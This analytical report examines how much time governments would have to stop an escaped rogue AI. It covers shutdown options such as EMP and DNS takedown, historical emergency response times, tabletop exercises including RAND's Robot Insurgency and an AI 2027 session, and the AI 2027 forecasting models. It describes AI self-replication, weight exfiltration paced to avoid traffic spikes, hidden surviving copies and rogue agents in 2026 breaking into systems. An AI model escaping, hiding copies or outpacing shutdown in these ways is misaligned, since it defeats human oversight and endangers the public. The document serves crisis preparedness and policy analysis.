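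The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which nuclear warheads exploded in space damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions. The atmosphere has to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long that takes, so the total time is also unknown.

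The pulses also might not destroy the right machines. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulses would probably damage power grids badly, which might stop the AI but would also cripple the human response. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Warning them first would make the response take longer, and they might object.

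The table lists who has to act and how long each response takes. The figures for closing a data centre are rough estimates, and the others come from OpenAI's rule and Vermeer's paper.

| Response | Who has to act | Time until it takes effect | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause runs at one company | The company's staff | About an hour | Delayed research |
| Close one data centre | Its operator or the electricity supplier | Minutes with the operator's help, otherwise perhaps a day or more | Outages for customers |
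| Switch off chosen infrastructure | Many owners, some abroad | No estimate | Loss of transport, water or power |
| Stop the domain name system | 12 root-server operators | About a day | Most online services |
| Withdraw backbone routes | Nearly all backbone companies | Assumed to be short once they cooperate | Nearly all online services |
| Disconnect exchange points | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | No estimate | Slow or broken connections |
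| Release a hunter AI | Governments or AI companies | No estimate | Possibly a second rogue AI |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The US armed forces | No estimate | Power grids, and possibly nuclear war |

A scenario in which a government shuts down the internet in an afternoon is optimistic about timing. Most of the delay would come from finding equipment and obtaining cooperation, and governments could do much of that before a crisis. Vermeer also concludes that planning with other countries in advance would make better options available than any the United States could improvise alone.

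### How quickly governments acted in other emergencies

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) argues that AI companies should report incidents within 24 hours, and collects response times from aviation, nuclear power and public health. The figures are accurate, but they measure the time from the start of each emergency to the official response. They include the time taken to notice the emergency and decide what to do, and some leave out much of the time taken to carry out the response.

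Ortega's fastest case is the closure of US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. That hour covers only the time until the order. The plane hit at 8:46 a.m., and at about 9:45 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all aircraft to land. Roughly 4,500 were in the air, and clearing the skies of civilian traffic took another two and a half hours, until about 12:15.

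The grounding of aircraft on September 11, 2001 was still remarkably fast. Air traffic controllers were on duty, could talk to nearly every pilot, and handled landings and diversions every day. They had never cleared the whole airspace before, and the 9/11 Commission called the order unprecedented, but their practice at the individual tasks was enough to carry it out.

An automatic shutdown can work as designed without ending an emergency. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but it kept producing heat, and part of the core melted over the following hours while operators misread their instruments. About 56 hours after the accident began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles of the plant to evacuate.

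The evacuation of Pripyat, the town next to Chernobyl, began about 36 hours after the explosion in 1986. Buses then took away nearly 50,000 people in about three hours. Most of the delay came from recognising the danger, deciding to act and assembling the buses, so deciding sooner would have helped a great deal. Singapore's response to SARS in 2003 took longer. The country began quarantining people on 24 March, just over three weeks after its first patient entered hospital, and Ortega reports that it contained the outbreak within 11 weeks.

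The airspace closure most resembles a company stopping its own runs, because one operator knew where everything was and could reach it. It is a poor guide to dealing with an AI that resists, because pilots obeyed the order and their planes would soon have run out of fuel anyway. United Airlines Flight 93 was still in the air when the order went out, and its hijackers ignored it.

The nuclear accidents are closer to the case of an AI confined to one company while officials argue about how bad things are. An escaped population of AIs is more like SARS, because the authorities have to trace cases they can't see while new ones appear. SARS took about eight days to pass from one patient to the next, so three weeks allowed only about three rounds of infection. A rogue population that doubled every 45 days would grow by about 40% in three weeks, so Singapore's pace might be fast enough. If the population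 doubled every few hours, even the pace of the airspace closure would be barely adequate, and matching that pace would require someone in the controllers' position, with staff on duty who could reach every large data centre at once.

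## How tabletop exercises set their clocks

Air traffic controllers could clear US airspace in 2001 partly because they handled the individual tasks every day. Exercises on rogue AI mostly rehearse the meeting at which leaders decide what to order, rather than the work of carrying out those orders. The players usually face a deadline that the designers chose in advance.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

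RAND ran this exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Smith and colleagues modelled it on the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which senior officials agree on advice for the president. It takes two hours and suits 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. Each player represents a government post but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefs the group at the start of each of the two turns.

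In the first turn, the players learn that a massive cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who it might be, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows what they want. The players review their first recommendations and make new ones.

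The four groups had very different memberships. Of the 50 places, 17 went to current or former US government officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level, and the rest went to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials. RAND mixed AI specialists with policymakers who had no technical background because both would probably be involved in a real crisis. It also changed the scenario slightly between the four sessions.

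#### What the players asked for

In the first turn, before they knew how far the agents had spread, players in all four groups questioned whether a wide shutdown was feasible, so they were interested in switching off only the riskiest equipment. They also asked how an emergency shutdown would affect the economy and people's lives, because nobody could tell them whether it would do more harm than the attack.

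The players worried about what might happen in the next few days. If they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They also wanted ways to deter China or other states from taking advantage of the confusion.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to work with China, and suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before a crisis. One group noted that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government might not be able to trust the phones it needed to coordinate a response.

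Two groups could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the government needed.

Many of the players' requests would take far longer than a week to fulfil. A government can't build backup systems for finance, food and health care in a week, or install physical switches in robots that people have already bought. The requests would be much the same if the second turn took place a month after the first, so the one-week interval matters less to the exercise's main recommendations than it might seem.

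### The week between the turns

Smith and colleagues say they set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving so quickly that they wanted to explore what a crisis could look like soon. They do not give a similar reason for the one-week gap after the first turn. A week is convenient for a discussion because an investigation can make progress while the first turn's decisions still matter, but a gap of three days or three weeks could have served the same purpose.

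The players also can't act during that week. They make recommendations at the first meeting and don't learn what has happened until seven days later. A real committee would probably meet at least once a day and change its mind as evidence came in. With only two turns, an order that takes effect in an afternoon is treated the same as one that takes six days, although that difference could decide whether a shutdown works.

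RAND wrote the story in advance, so the second turn brings the same bad news whatever the players recommend in the first. A group hears that the agents have spread whether it wanted to isolate every suspicious data centre or confront China. Smith and colleagues write that the second turn in their exercises changes the crisis "usually for the worse", though sometimes the crisis only takes an unexpected direction. This is sensible, because the players would have little to discuss in the second hour if their first response had worked.

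The script gives every group the same briefing however quickly it acts, so no group can succeed by acting early. The exercise therefore doesn't test whether a faster government would have done better, though players may reasonably feel after two hours that a week of normal government was too slow.

The script also makes the exercise easier by having the cause of the attack become clear on schedule. In 2026, Hugging Face worked out within five days of noticing an intrusion that an AI agent was responsible, so a week is plausible for that step. Finding out whose agents they were took longer and depended on OpenAI getting in touch. In RAND's second turn, the players still wanted a reliable way to trace the agents' origin or owner. The exercise would probably be harder if investigators were still unsure after a week, because the players would have to choose between confronting China and cooperating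 with it when either could be a disastrous mistake.

The decision window can't be calculated from this exercise because the scenario gives neither the date the agents escaped nor an entrenchment point. When the first turn begins, the attack is already visible and the agents are causing damage in several countries. By the second turn they are "worldwide", but the scenario doesn't give the number of copies on either day, so the doubling time can't be calculated either. The population could have grown by a tenth during the week or by a factor of a thousand.

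The date is also imprecise. The report's summary of the scenario places the first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the sessions, although the format calls for a gap of 12 to 18 months. The discrepancy hardly matters, because players were told to assume that technology, politics and weaknesses in infrastructure had stayed roughly the same. That instruction saves a lot of explanation, but it also rules out the possibility that governments would use the extra time to prepare.

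RAND could test how much the interval matters by giving some groups a day between turns and others a month. If both sets of groups made the same recommendations, the choice of a week would not be affecting the advice. If only the groups with a day wanted to bypass Congress, the designers' choice of interval would be affecting it. The test would need many more than four runs, because a group of officials and a group of junior analysts may disagree for reasons unrelated to time.

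The next steps that Smith and colleagues propose come fairly close. Future runs may let players analyse and attribute the attack rapidly, or give them better-protected infrastructure. Rapid attribution would shorten one of the lags and show whether players used the time they gained, but not how much time a real government would have.

### Deadlines in RAND's other games

Girven, writing for RAND's team in its newsletter, says the rogue-agent exercise belongs to a series of 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 27 player-hours per session, or 13 to 14 people for two hours. Each of them can speak for less than ten minutes on average, and briefings reduce that time further.

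*Two Moonshots*, which RAND ran six times, has a deadline that the players can question. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support, saying its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI. Neither claim has to be true, and Predd and colleagues report that players spent time judging whether such technical claims were credible and disagreed about what AGI meant.

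Those definitions affected how long the players thought they had to act. Someone who sees AGI as the finish line of a race will think much less time is left than someone who sees it as one more software improvement, even if both have the same briefing papers. *Two Moonshots* is therefore better than the rogue-agent exercise for studying how people form beliefs about deadlines, although it has no rogue AI.

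In the seven *Societal Warfare* games, which ran from June 2025 to April 2026, China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and about losing jobs to AI. The campaign starts with propaganda and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND, the players, who included former federal officials, academics and law students, struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond "within useful time frames".

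The designers controlled both the evidence and the length of the session, so the delay does not measure how slow attribution is. The explanation for the delay is more convincing. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage overlapped so much that players could not easily tell them apart, and real investigators would have the same trouble. State and local officials might also face the campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

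### Games that leave more to the players

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decision games, tabletop exercises and full-scale wargames. A decision game takes an hour or two, and the players' choices often serve only as material for discussion. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator usually works out the consequences of those choices. A full-scale wargame lasts for days and can take a year to plan. RAND calls its format a tabletop exercise, but by this classification it is closer to a decision game.

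The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the think tank ran in Washington in April 2025. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and hints that China might have discovered AGI. Some participants played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign governments, including China's.

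The organisers concluded that the usual ways of handling a crisis might fail against AI threats because the threats are so fast and ambiguous. The ambiguity is easier to accept as a finding than the speed, since OpenAI's staff really did see alerts in June 2026 without understanding what they meant. The speed was part of the scenario, and participants who must respond in real time to one new development after another will find events fast, whatever the developments are.

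#### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and Avin's own game, *Intelligence Rising*, covers years of AI development instead of a single crisis, long enough for an American election to change the president. There are usually four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then announces the results. The 43 games the authors reviewed took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted about four and a half hours on average.

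In the game's original rules, each team can take only two policy actions per turn. Teams decide separately how to invest in AI research, which moves them along a prepared tree of technologies. The limit forces teams to set priorities, as real leaders must, but it also restricts how much a government can do before the next advance in AI. With ten actions, the same players might pass a law, negotiate with China and inspect a laboratory in one turn.

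Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments in their games are slow and tend to react to events rather than anticipate them. The limit on actions per turn probably explains some of this, but it can't explain all of it, because players also had trouble trusting one another, and even teams that had agreed to slow down often deceived their partners.

Players can propose nearly anything, and the facilitator decides on the spot what happens, including how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The three facilitators made these decisions somewhat differently. They also designed the game and wrote the paper about it, and they acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. A pattern that recurs across their games may therefore be something the players keep discovering or something the facilitators expect.

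#### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

The AI Futures Project used earlier games as a source for *AI 2027* and also turned the scenario into an exercise. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives one player's account of a session in Washington based on the scenario. The AI went rogue unmistakably, and the players agreed to unplug all the servers in the world, which took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers, and the players concluded that they had lost.

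This exercise is unusual in specifying the time needed to carry out a worldwide shutdown, for which no published estimate exists. The player does not explain the source of the figure. A few months seems reasonable for an operation that needs the consent of many governments and visits to thousands of buildings, but the figure could equally have been a facilitator's guess.

A faster shutdown might not have saved the players, because a single hidden copy was enough to defeat them and an AI could hide one in an afternoon. If the AI did so before the shutdown began, the entrenchment point had already passed, and finishing in a week would have led to the same result. The delay would matter only if the AI needed those months to find hiding places or become more capable.

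The players also didn't play out what the hidden AI did next. In a discussion at the end, they largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people. Many of them were well-known AI thinkers or former officials, so their judgement deserves attention. But people who attend an exercise based on *AI 2027* may be more inclined than most to believe that a single superintelligence would win. Another group could have decided that an AI confined to a few computers, with the world's data centres switched off, was in serious trouble.

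The player adds that the shutdown had disabled every AI that might have fought the rogue one. This complicates emergency planning, because a government that wants to use hunter AIs has to leave some data centres open during a shutdown.

### Exercises that governments run themselves

Governments have begun running exercises on AI too, though several concern attackers who use AI rather than an AI that nobody controls. Shamir and colleagues ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The sessions used RAND's two-turn method, so the officials also received their crisis in two instalments.

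In 2024, the US federal government held its first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA, the agency responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure, brought together more than 50 specialists at a Microsoft building in Virginia for four hours. The FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI and Nvidia took part. Participants worked through how to share information and coordinate after a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. The AI company Scale AI hosted a second exercise, and CISA says the two sessions helped refine a playbook for companies and government agencies to use together.

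Practice in sharing information would have been useful for the Medicare breach. OpenAI had taken part in CISA's exercise, and two years later it reported the breach to an Australian inbox meant for security tips from the public. A playbook written for American agencies did not settle whom to contact in Canberra. Agreeing on that contact beforehand would shorten the delay regardless of how fast AI agents spread.

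The US Army's tabletop exercise of April 2026 focused on the speed of AI cyberattacks. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes how 14 technology company executives spent half a day on a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an adversary's AI attacked Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. The Army wanted to speed up its adoption of AI agents for cyber defence and hoped to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

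The scenario started from the premise that human defenders were too slow, so participants could hardly conclude otherwise. That may well be right, given how quickly OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems. But many of the companies in the room sell the kind of tools the Army was looking for, and nobody there had much reason to dispute a premise that made those tools necessary.

Members of Congress held a war game in July 2026. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* says the Center for Strategic and International Studies hosted it and set it during a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027. In the scenario, suspected Chinese hackers attacked ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an AI agent trained on public material about both countries' cyber strategies simulated the attacks.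 An AI opponent like this could let the pace of a crisis depend on what the players do, which a prepared script can't. For a rogue-AI exercise, someone would still have to decide how quickly the simulated agent could copy itself.

EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the G7 countries intend to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks because financial services have become so digital and interconnected, though they had not set a date by mid-October. The British government is working on its response to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The concern is reasonable, but the announcement gives no figure that an exercise designer could use.

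### What AI companies are rehearsing

The private exercises that Axios reported in October 2026 start with a catastrophe and focus on its political consequences. In the report, which Ya Libnan republished, executives expect an event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The attack could come from a swarm of agents escaping a test or from a person misusing a publicly available model. Much of the planning is about how to educate members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that follow.

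Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but that forecast doesn't cover how long leaders would have to respond once it began. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* points out that ordinary companies run similar continuity exercises, so holding one is not evidence that a disaster is near. The insiders' forecast is more worrying, although Axios gives no calculation behind it.

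In *The Day After 2* (2026), the cybersecurity scholar Sean Lawson argues that cyber policy has repeated this script for thirty years. The script's premises are that catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic, and that Washington will act only after a disaster unless the scenario itself frightens politicians into acting first. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

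Lawson's objection also applies to dates. An executive can rehearse a crisis set next year and tell a reporter that one is likely next year, and officials can then plan an exercise around the reporter's story, without anyone having added evidence. Two of RAND's groups also discussed the danger of public panic, which fits the pattern Lawson describes. But the rogue agents of 2026 broke into real systems, so planners now have evidence beyond scenarios that such incidents happen.

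The table gives the clearest examples of deadlines in these exercises.

| Exercise | Interval or speed in the story | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | One week until the cause is known | The designers' script |
| Two Moonshots | 12 months until China's target date for AGI | A claim in the script that players can doubt |
| Intelligence Rising | Years of AI development | The rules and the facilitator |
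| Session based on *AI 2027* | A few months to shut down AI worldwide | Not explained |
| US Army | Attacks faster than human defenders | The premise of the scenario |

### Finding gaps and measuring delays

Designers generally make modest claims for these exercises. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what information players sought, which capabilities they lacked and which plans needed writing. *Intelligence Rising* is mainly a teaching game for exploring plausible futures and making people aware of catastrophic risks. None of these aims requires the designers to know how fast an AI would spread.

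Exercises can reveal missing plans. When several groups of experienced officials ask for a list of equipment to unplug and nobody can produce one, it is fair to suspect that no usable list exists. After the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, participant Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. There might be secret plans that the players did not know about or could not mention, but a plan would be hard to use if the people who would attend the crisis meeting didn't know about it.

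Exercises can also expose unclear authority. RAND's players did not know how the government would get private companies, some of them abroad, to switch off their machines. They also disagreed about who was responsible for the attack. The government could not both prepare to confront China and ask for its help, however much time it had, so a government would benefit from deciding in advance what to do while the culprit is unknown.

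How fast an AI spreads depends on computing hardware, money and the quality of defences. Tabletop exercises test none of these, so adding more players or more senior ones would not help measure that speed. Experiments such as Palisade Research's are better suited to measuring it, even though they use artificially vulnerable machines.

Governments could, however, measure some of their own delays by running drills, in which people carry out part of the response. Officials could telephone every large data-centre operator in the country on a Sunday night and record how long it took to reach someone with the power to disconnect a site. They could do the same with the twelve organisations that run the internet's root servers. Designers of the next exercise could then use measured figures instead of guesses for this part of the execution time.

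## Whether the intervals come from evidence, judgement or the needs of the story

Until governments run such drills, planners have to work with the figures in existing scenarios and exercises. Some of these figures come from server logs, and writers chose others so that a crisis would happen before the next chapter, but both kinds look equally precise.

A time interval in a scenario or exercise can have any of five origins. It may have been measured in a real incident or an experiment. It may have been calculated from stated inputs, so that a reader who disputes an input can redo the calculation. It may be the judgement of an expert who can give reasons for it but not a calculation. It may come by analogy from another kind of event, such as a computer worm or an epidemic. Or it may have been chosen to suit the format, because an exercise needed a second turn or a plot needed a deadline.

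Most intervals mix several of these, so the table goes by whichever seems to contribute most.

| Interval | Source | Main origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes for an AI to copy itself | Palisade Research | Measurement | Researchers tested it on deliberately vulnerable machines |
| 3 days to 8 weeks until an operator notices | Incidents of 2026 | Measurement | Logs and incident reports give the dates |
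| Under 2 hours to steal Agent-2 | *AI 2027* | Calculation | File size and connection speed give the transfer time, though the rest is judgement |
| 9 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | *AI 2027* | Calculation | A model produces it from estimated inputs |
| About 45 days for rogue AIs to double | Ånestrand | Expert judgement | It follows from population counts that Ånestrand estimated |
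| About 2.5 years from the loss of control to the attack | *AI 2027* | Expert judgement | The authors estimate how long an AI would need to build up industry |
| A day until most website lookups fail | Vermeer | Expert judgement | Vermeer knows the system, but nobody has switched it off |
| A few months to unplug the world's servers | Session based on *AI 2027* | Expert judgement | Somebody in the room apparently estimated it |
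| 15 minutes to infect a billion devices | Gwern | Analogy | It is a plausible speed for a computer worm |
| An hour to several weeks for an official response | Ortega | Analogy | The figures come from aviation, nuclear power and disease |
| About 3 months from discovery to the loss of control | *AI 2027* | Format or plot | The committee has to vote before Agent-5 arrives |
| An escape that the company announces at once | *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Format or plot | The announcement sets off the public crisis |
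| One week until the cause is known | RAND | Format or plot | The exercise has two turns |

There is less evidence for the timing of the later stages of a crisis than for the early ones. People have measured how fast an AI can copy itself and how long operators take to notice one misbehaving. Nobody has measured how long an AI takes to entrench itself, so every figure for when it becomes too late to stop one is either an estimate or was chosen to suit the story.

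An interval based on evidence isn't necessarily more accurate than one based on judgement. Palisade Research measured its 50 minutes on machines that nobody was defending, so an expert's guess about defended machines might be closer to what an escaped AI would achieve.

A calculation can also cover less of an interval than it seems to. In *AI 2027*, about 25 servers each leak some 4% of a roughly 3-terabyte file, at under a gigabyte per second to avoid a visible spike in traffic. Each piece is about 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to leave the data centre. Most of the two hours presumably goes on breaking into the servers and extracting encryption keys, and the transfer calculation doesn't cover the time needed for either.

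### How the best-documented scenario came about

*AI 2027* explains its method more fully than other rogue-AI stories do. It was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the writing started again. The website mentions one restart, while the print edition mentions many and adds that "much of this is guesswork".

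The team says it wasn't aiming at any particular ending. It finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives different figures, with more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers. A long list of reviewers shows that many people had a chance to object, but not that they agreed. The list includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compares the scenario with a Netflix thriller in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* and calls its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

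The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 to make it more engaging. There is no sign that the rewrite changed any dates, but a readable story has to leave out most of the ranges. The story therefore places events in specific months, and the probability distributions appear in the forecasting supplements published with it.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that launched the scenario, Alexander says that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the start of rapid self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year and because the date "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggests reading the result as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

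#### What a factor of five does to a deadline

The team considers its forecast for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it could extrapolate trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The progress it describes during 2027 is roughly its median guess, but it thinks events could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

That range applies to AI research, not to government deadlines. But a deadline that depends on AI research varies by the same range, and the people who have to respond don't speed up to match. If officials had a month before an AI became entrenched, they would need fifteen days of it. Twelve would go to establishing whose agents were loose, which is how long OpenAI and Hugging Face took, and three to a shutdown.

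| Pace of AI progress | Time to entrenchment | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | 6 days | None (9 days too late) |
| As expected | 30 days | 15 days |
| Five times slower | 150 days | 135 days |

A government could pass a law at the slow end, but at the fast end the deadline would pass before it had found out what happened. The Oversight Committee's three months would become 15 months at the slow end or 18 days at the fast end. Regaining control takes a few weeks in the slowdown ending, so the same vote might come too late at the fast end.

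### What the forecasting models cover

Two of the supplements produce dates for AI progress. The timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of the best programmer at an AI company faster and more cheaply. The scenario puts this in March 2027. The takeoff forecast covers the next steps, which are an AI better than any human at AI research (August), one vastly better at it than any human (November) and superintelligence (December).

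For each step, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need if they worked on software alone, then how much AI would speed them up. A comment on the AI newsletter Interconnects summarises the argument for the step from coder to researcher, and puts the human-only time at perhaps five years. The scenario allows five months, which requires an average speed-up of

*60 months ÷ 5 months = 12*

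In the story, AI speeds up algorithmic research 4-fold in March, 10-fold in June and 25-fold by August. If the speed-up rises steadily between those dates, it averages about 11-fold, so the story is consistent with the calculation. But the speed-ups and the five years that humans alone would need are estimates. If humans would need ten years, the step would take longer, but less than twice as long, because the AI keeps improving in the meantime.

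The date on which the safety team catches Agent-4, the month it takes a whistleblower to contact a newspaper and the weeks that outside researchers need to expose the AI all depend on what people do, and the models don't produce them. Some intervals of this kind are still tied to a modelled date. December is the last month in which humans could keep control, probably because superintelligence arrives then, and if the takeoff model had put its arrival in June 2028, the last month would presumably have moved too. The timing of the leak isn't tied to a modelled date, since an employee might go to the press within a day or never.

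These models also don't cover an AI that escapes. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that autonomous replication was a danger but not the main one. He worries more about AIs that people voluntarily give power to. The scenario's research is therefore a weak source for how fast escaped copies multiply or how long they stay hidden, even if every milestone is right.

### A physicist's critique of the timelines model

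In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of the timelines forecast and its code, focusing mainly on a curve.

The model uses METR's measure of an AI's "time horizon", the length of task that the AI can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long a human would take. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth in the 80%-reliability horizon, before allowing for AI's own help with research, and about 40% to something faster. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

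*t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months*

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and *t* approaches 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Someone tested this by cutting the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

The physicist accepted that such a curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, even though the result was very sensitive to that figure. One of the forecasters' arguments for accelerating growth was that companies now release models sooner after training them. The physicist pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which weakened the case for acceleration.

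Two of the scenario's authors replied. They dropped the argument about release dates, admitted that a graph they had publicised did not closely represent their model's typical output, and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They still defended the forecast, arguing that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it is also a choice, and that their model was the "least bad" one available. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

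The critic was right that much of the answer was built into the shape of the curve, although a forecaster can't wait for data on something that has never happened, as the authors argued. A simulation with many decimal places can still make an intuition look like a result. One participant in the discussion suggested that the views of well-informed people came first and the model was used to check them against known trends. That reading seems fair, and it places the arrival date closer to expert judgement than to calculation.

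The critique didn't examine the takeoff forecast, so it doesn't change the estimate of nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence. It does give readers a reason to ask which inputs that estimate depends on most.

### Forecast revisions from July 2025 to November 2026

The group has revised its arrival dates repeatedly since publication. The table gives medians for the full automation of coding, except in the last row. The definition of that milestone changed slightly with the December 2025 forecast.

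| Date of forecast | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 | Original publication |
| July 2025 | Model's median 1.5 years later | Updates to the timelines model |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | New forecasting methods and evidence |
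| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

New data caused only part of the change in the forecasts. AI Futures Project reports that in April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both concluded from new measurements that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also changed his mind about what the measurements meant, cutting the time horizon that full automation would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

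By August the group had a method that depended less on such thresholds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a 2-fold speedup, and assumed that the excess over 1 would double every five months and that full automation would arrive at 20-fold. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast was somewhat earlier. The group was still far from agreement, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

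The November revision followed a METR report based on an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration below 4%.

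Reality lags behind the scenario on other measures, so whether it is ahead or behind depends heavily on what is counted. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario predicts, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so progress could really be accelerating there while remaining slower elsewhere. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts covered the group's earlier finding that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace. That figure mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up from AI was then only 17% of the prediction.

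#### Why a new arrival date leaves the length of a crisis open

When the December forecast put superintelligence in 2034, The Independent reported a delay to a "doom timeline". The later date does not necessarily make the scenario gentler, because a forecaster who is wrong about when events will start may still be right about how long they will take.

A delay can start the same events later or slow them down. If everything happens two years later, the committee still has three months, but if everything happens at 65% of the speed, it has about four and a half. Kokotajlo told readers of the AI Futures Project blog that the sequence of events still looked basically right but would probably take about two years longer, which is consistent with either kind of delay.

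The two quantities can move in opposite directions. In August 2026 the group's arrival dates moved slightly closer, but Lifland and colleagues also added to their model the training that an AI needs before it can benefit from better software. This change lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. This acceleration depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement without more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about the step from AI research to those fields.

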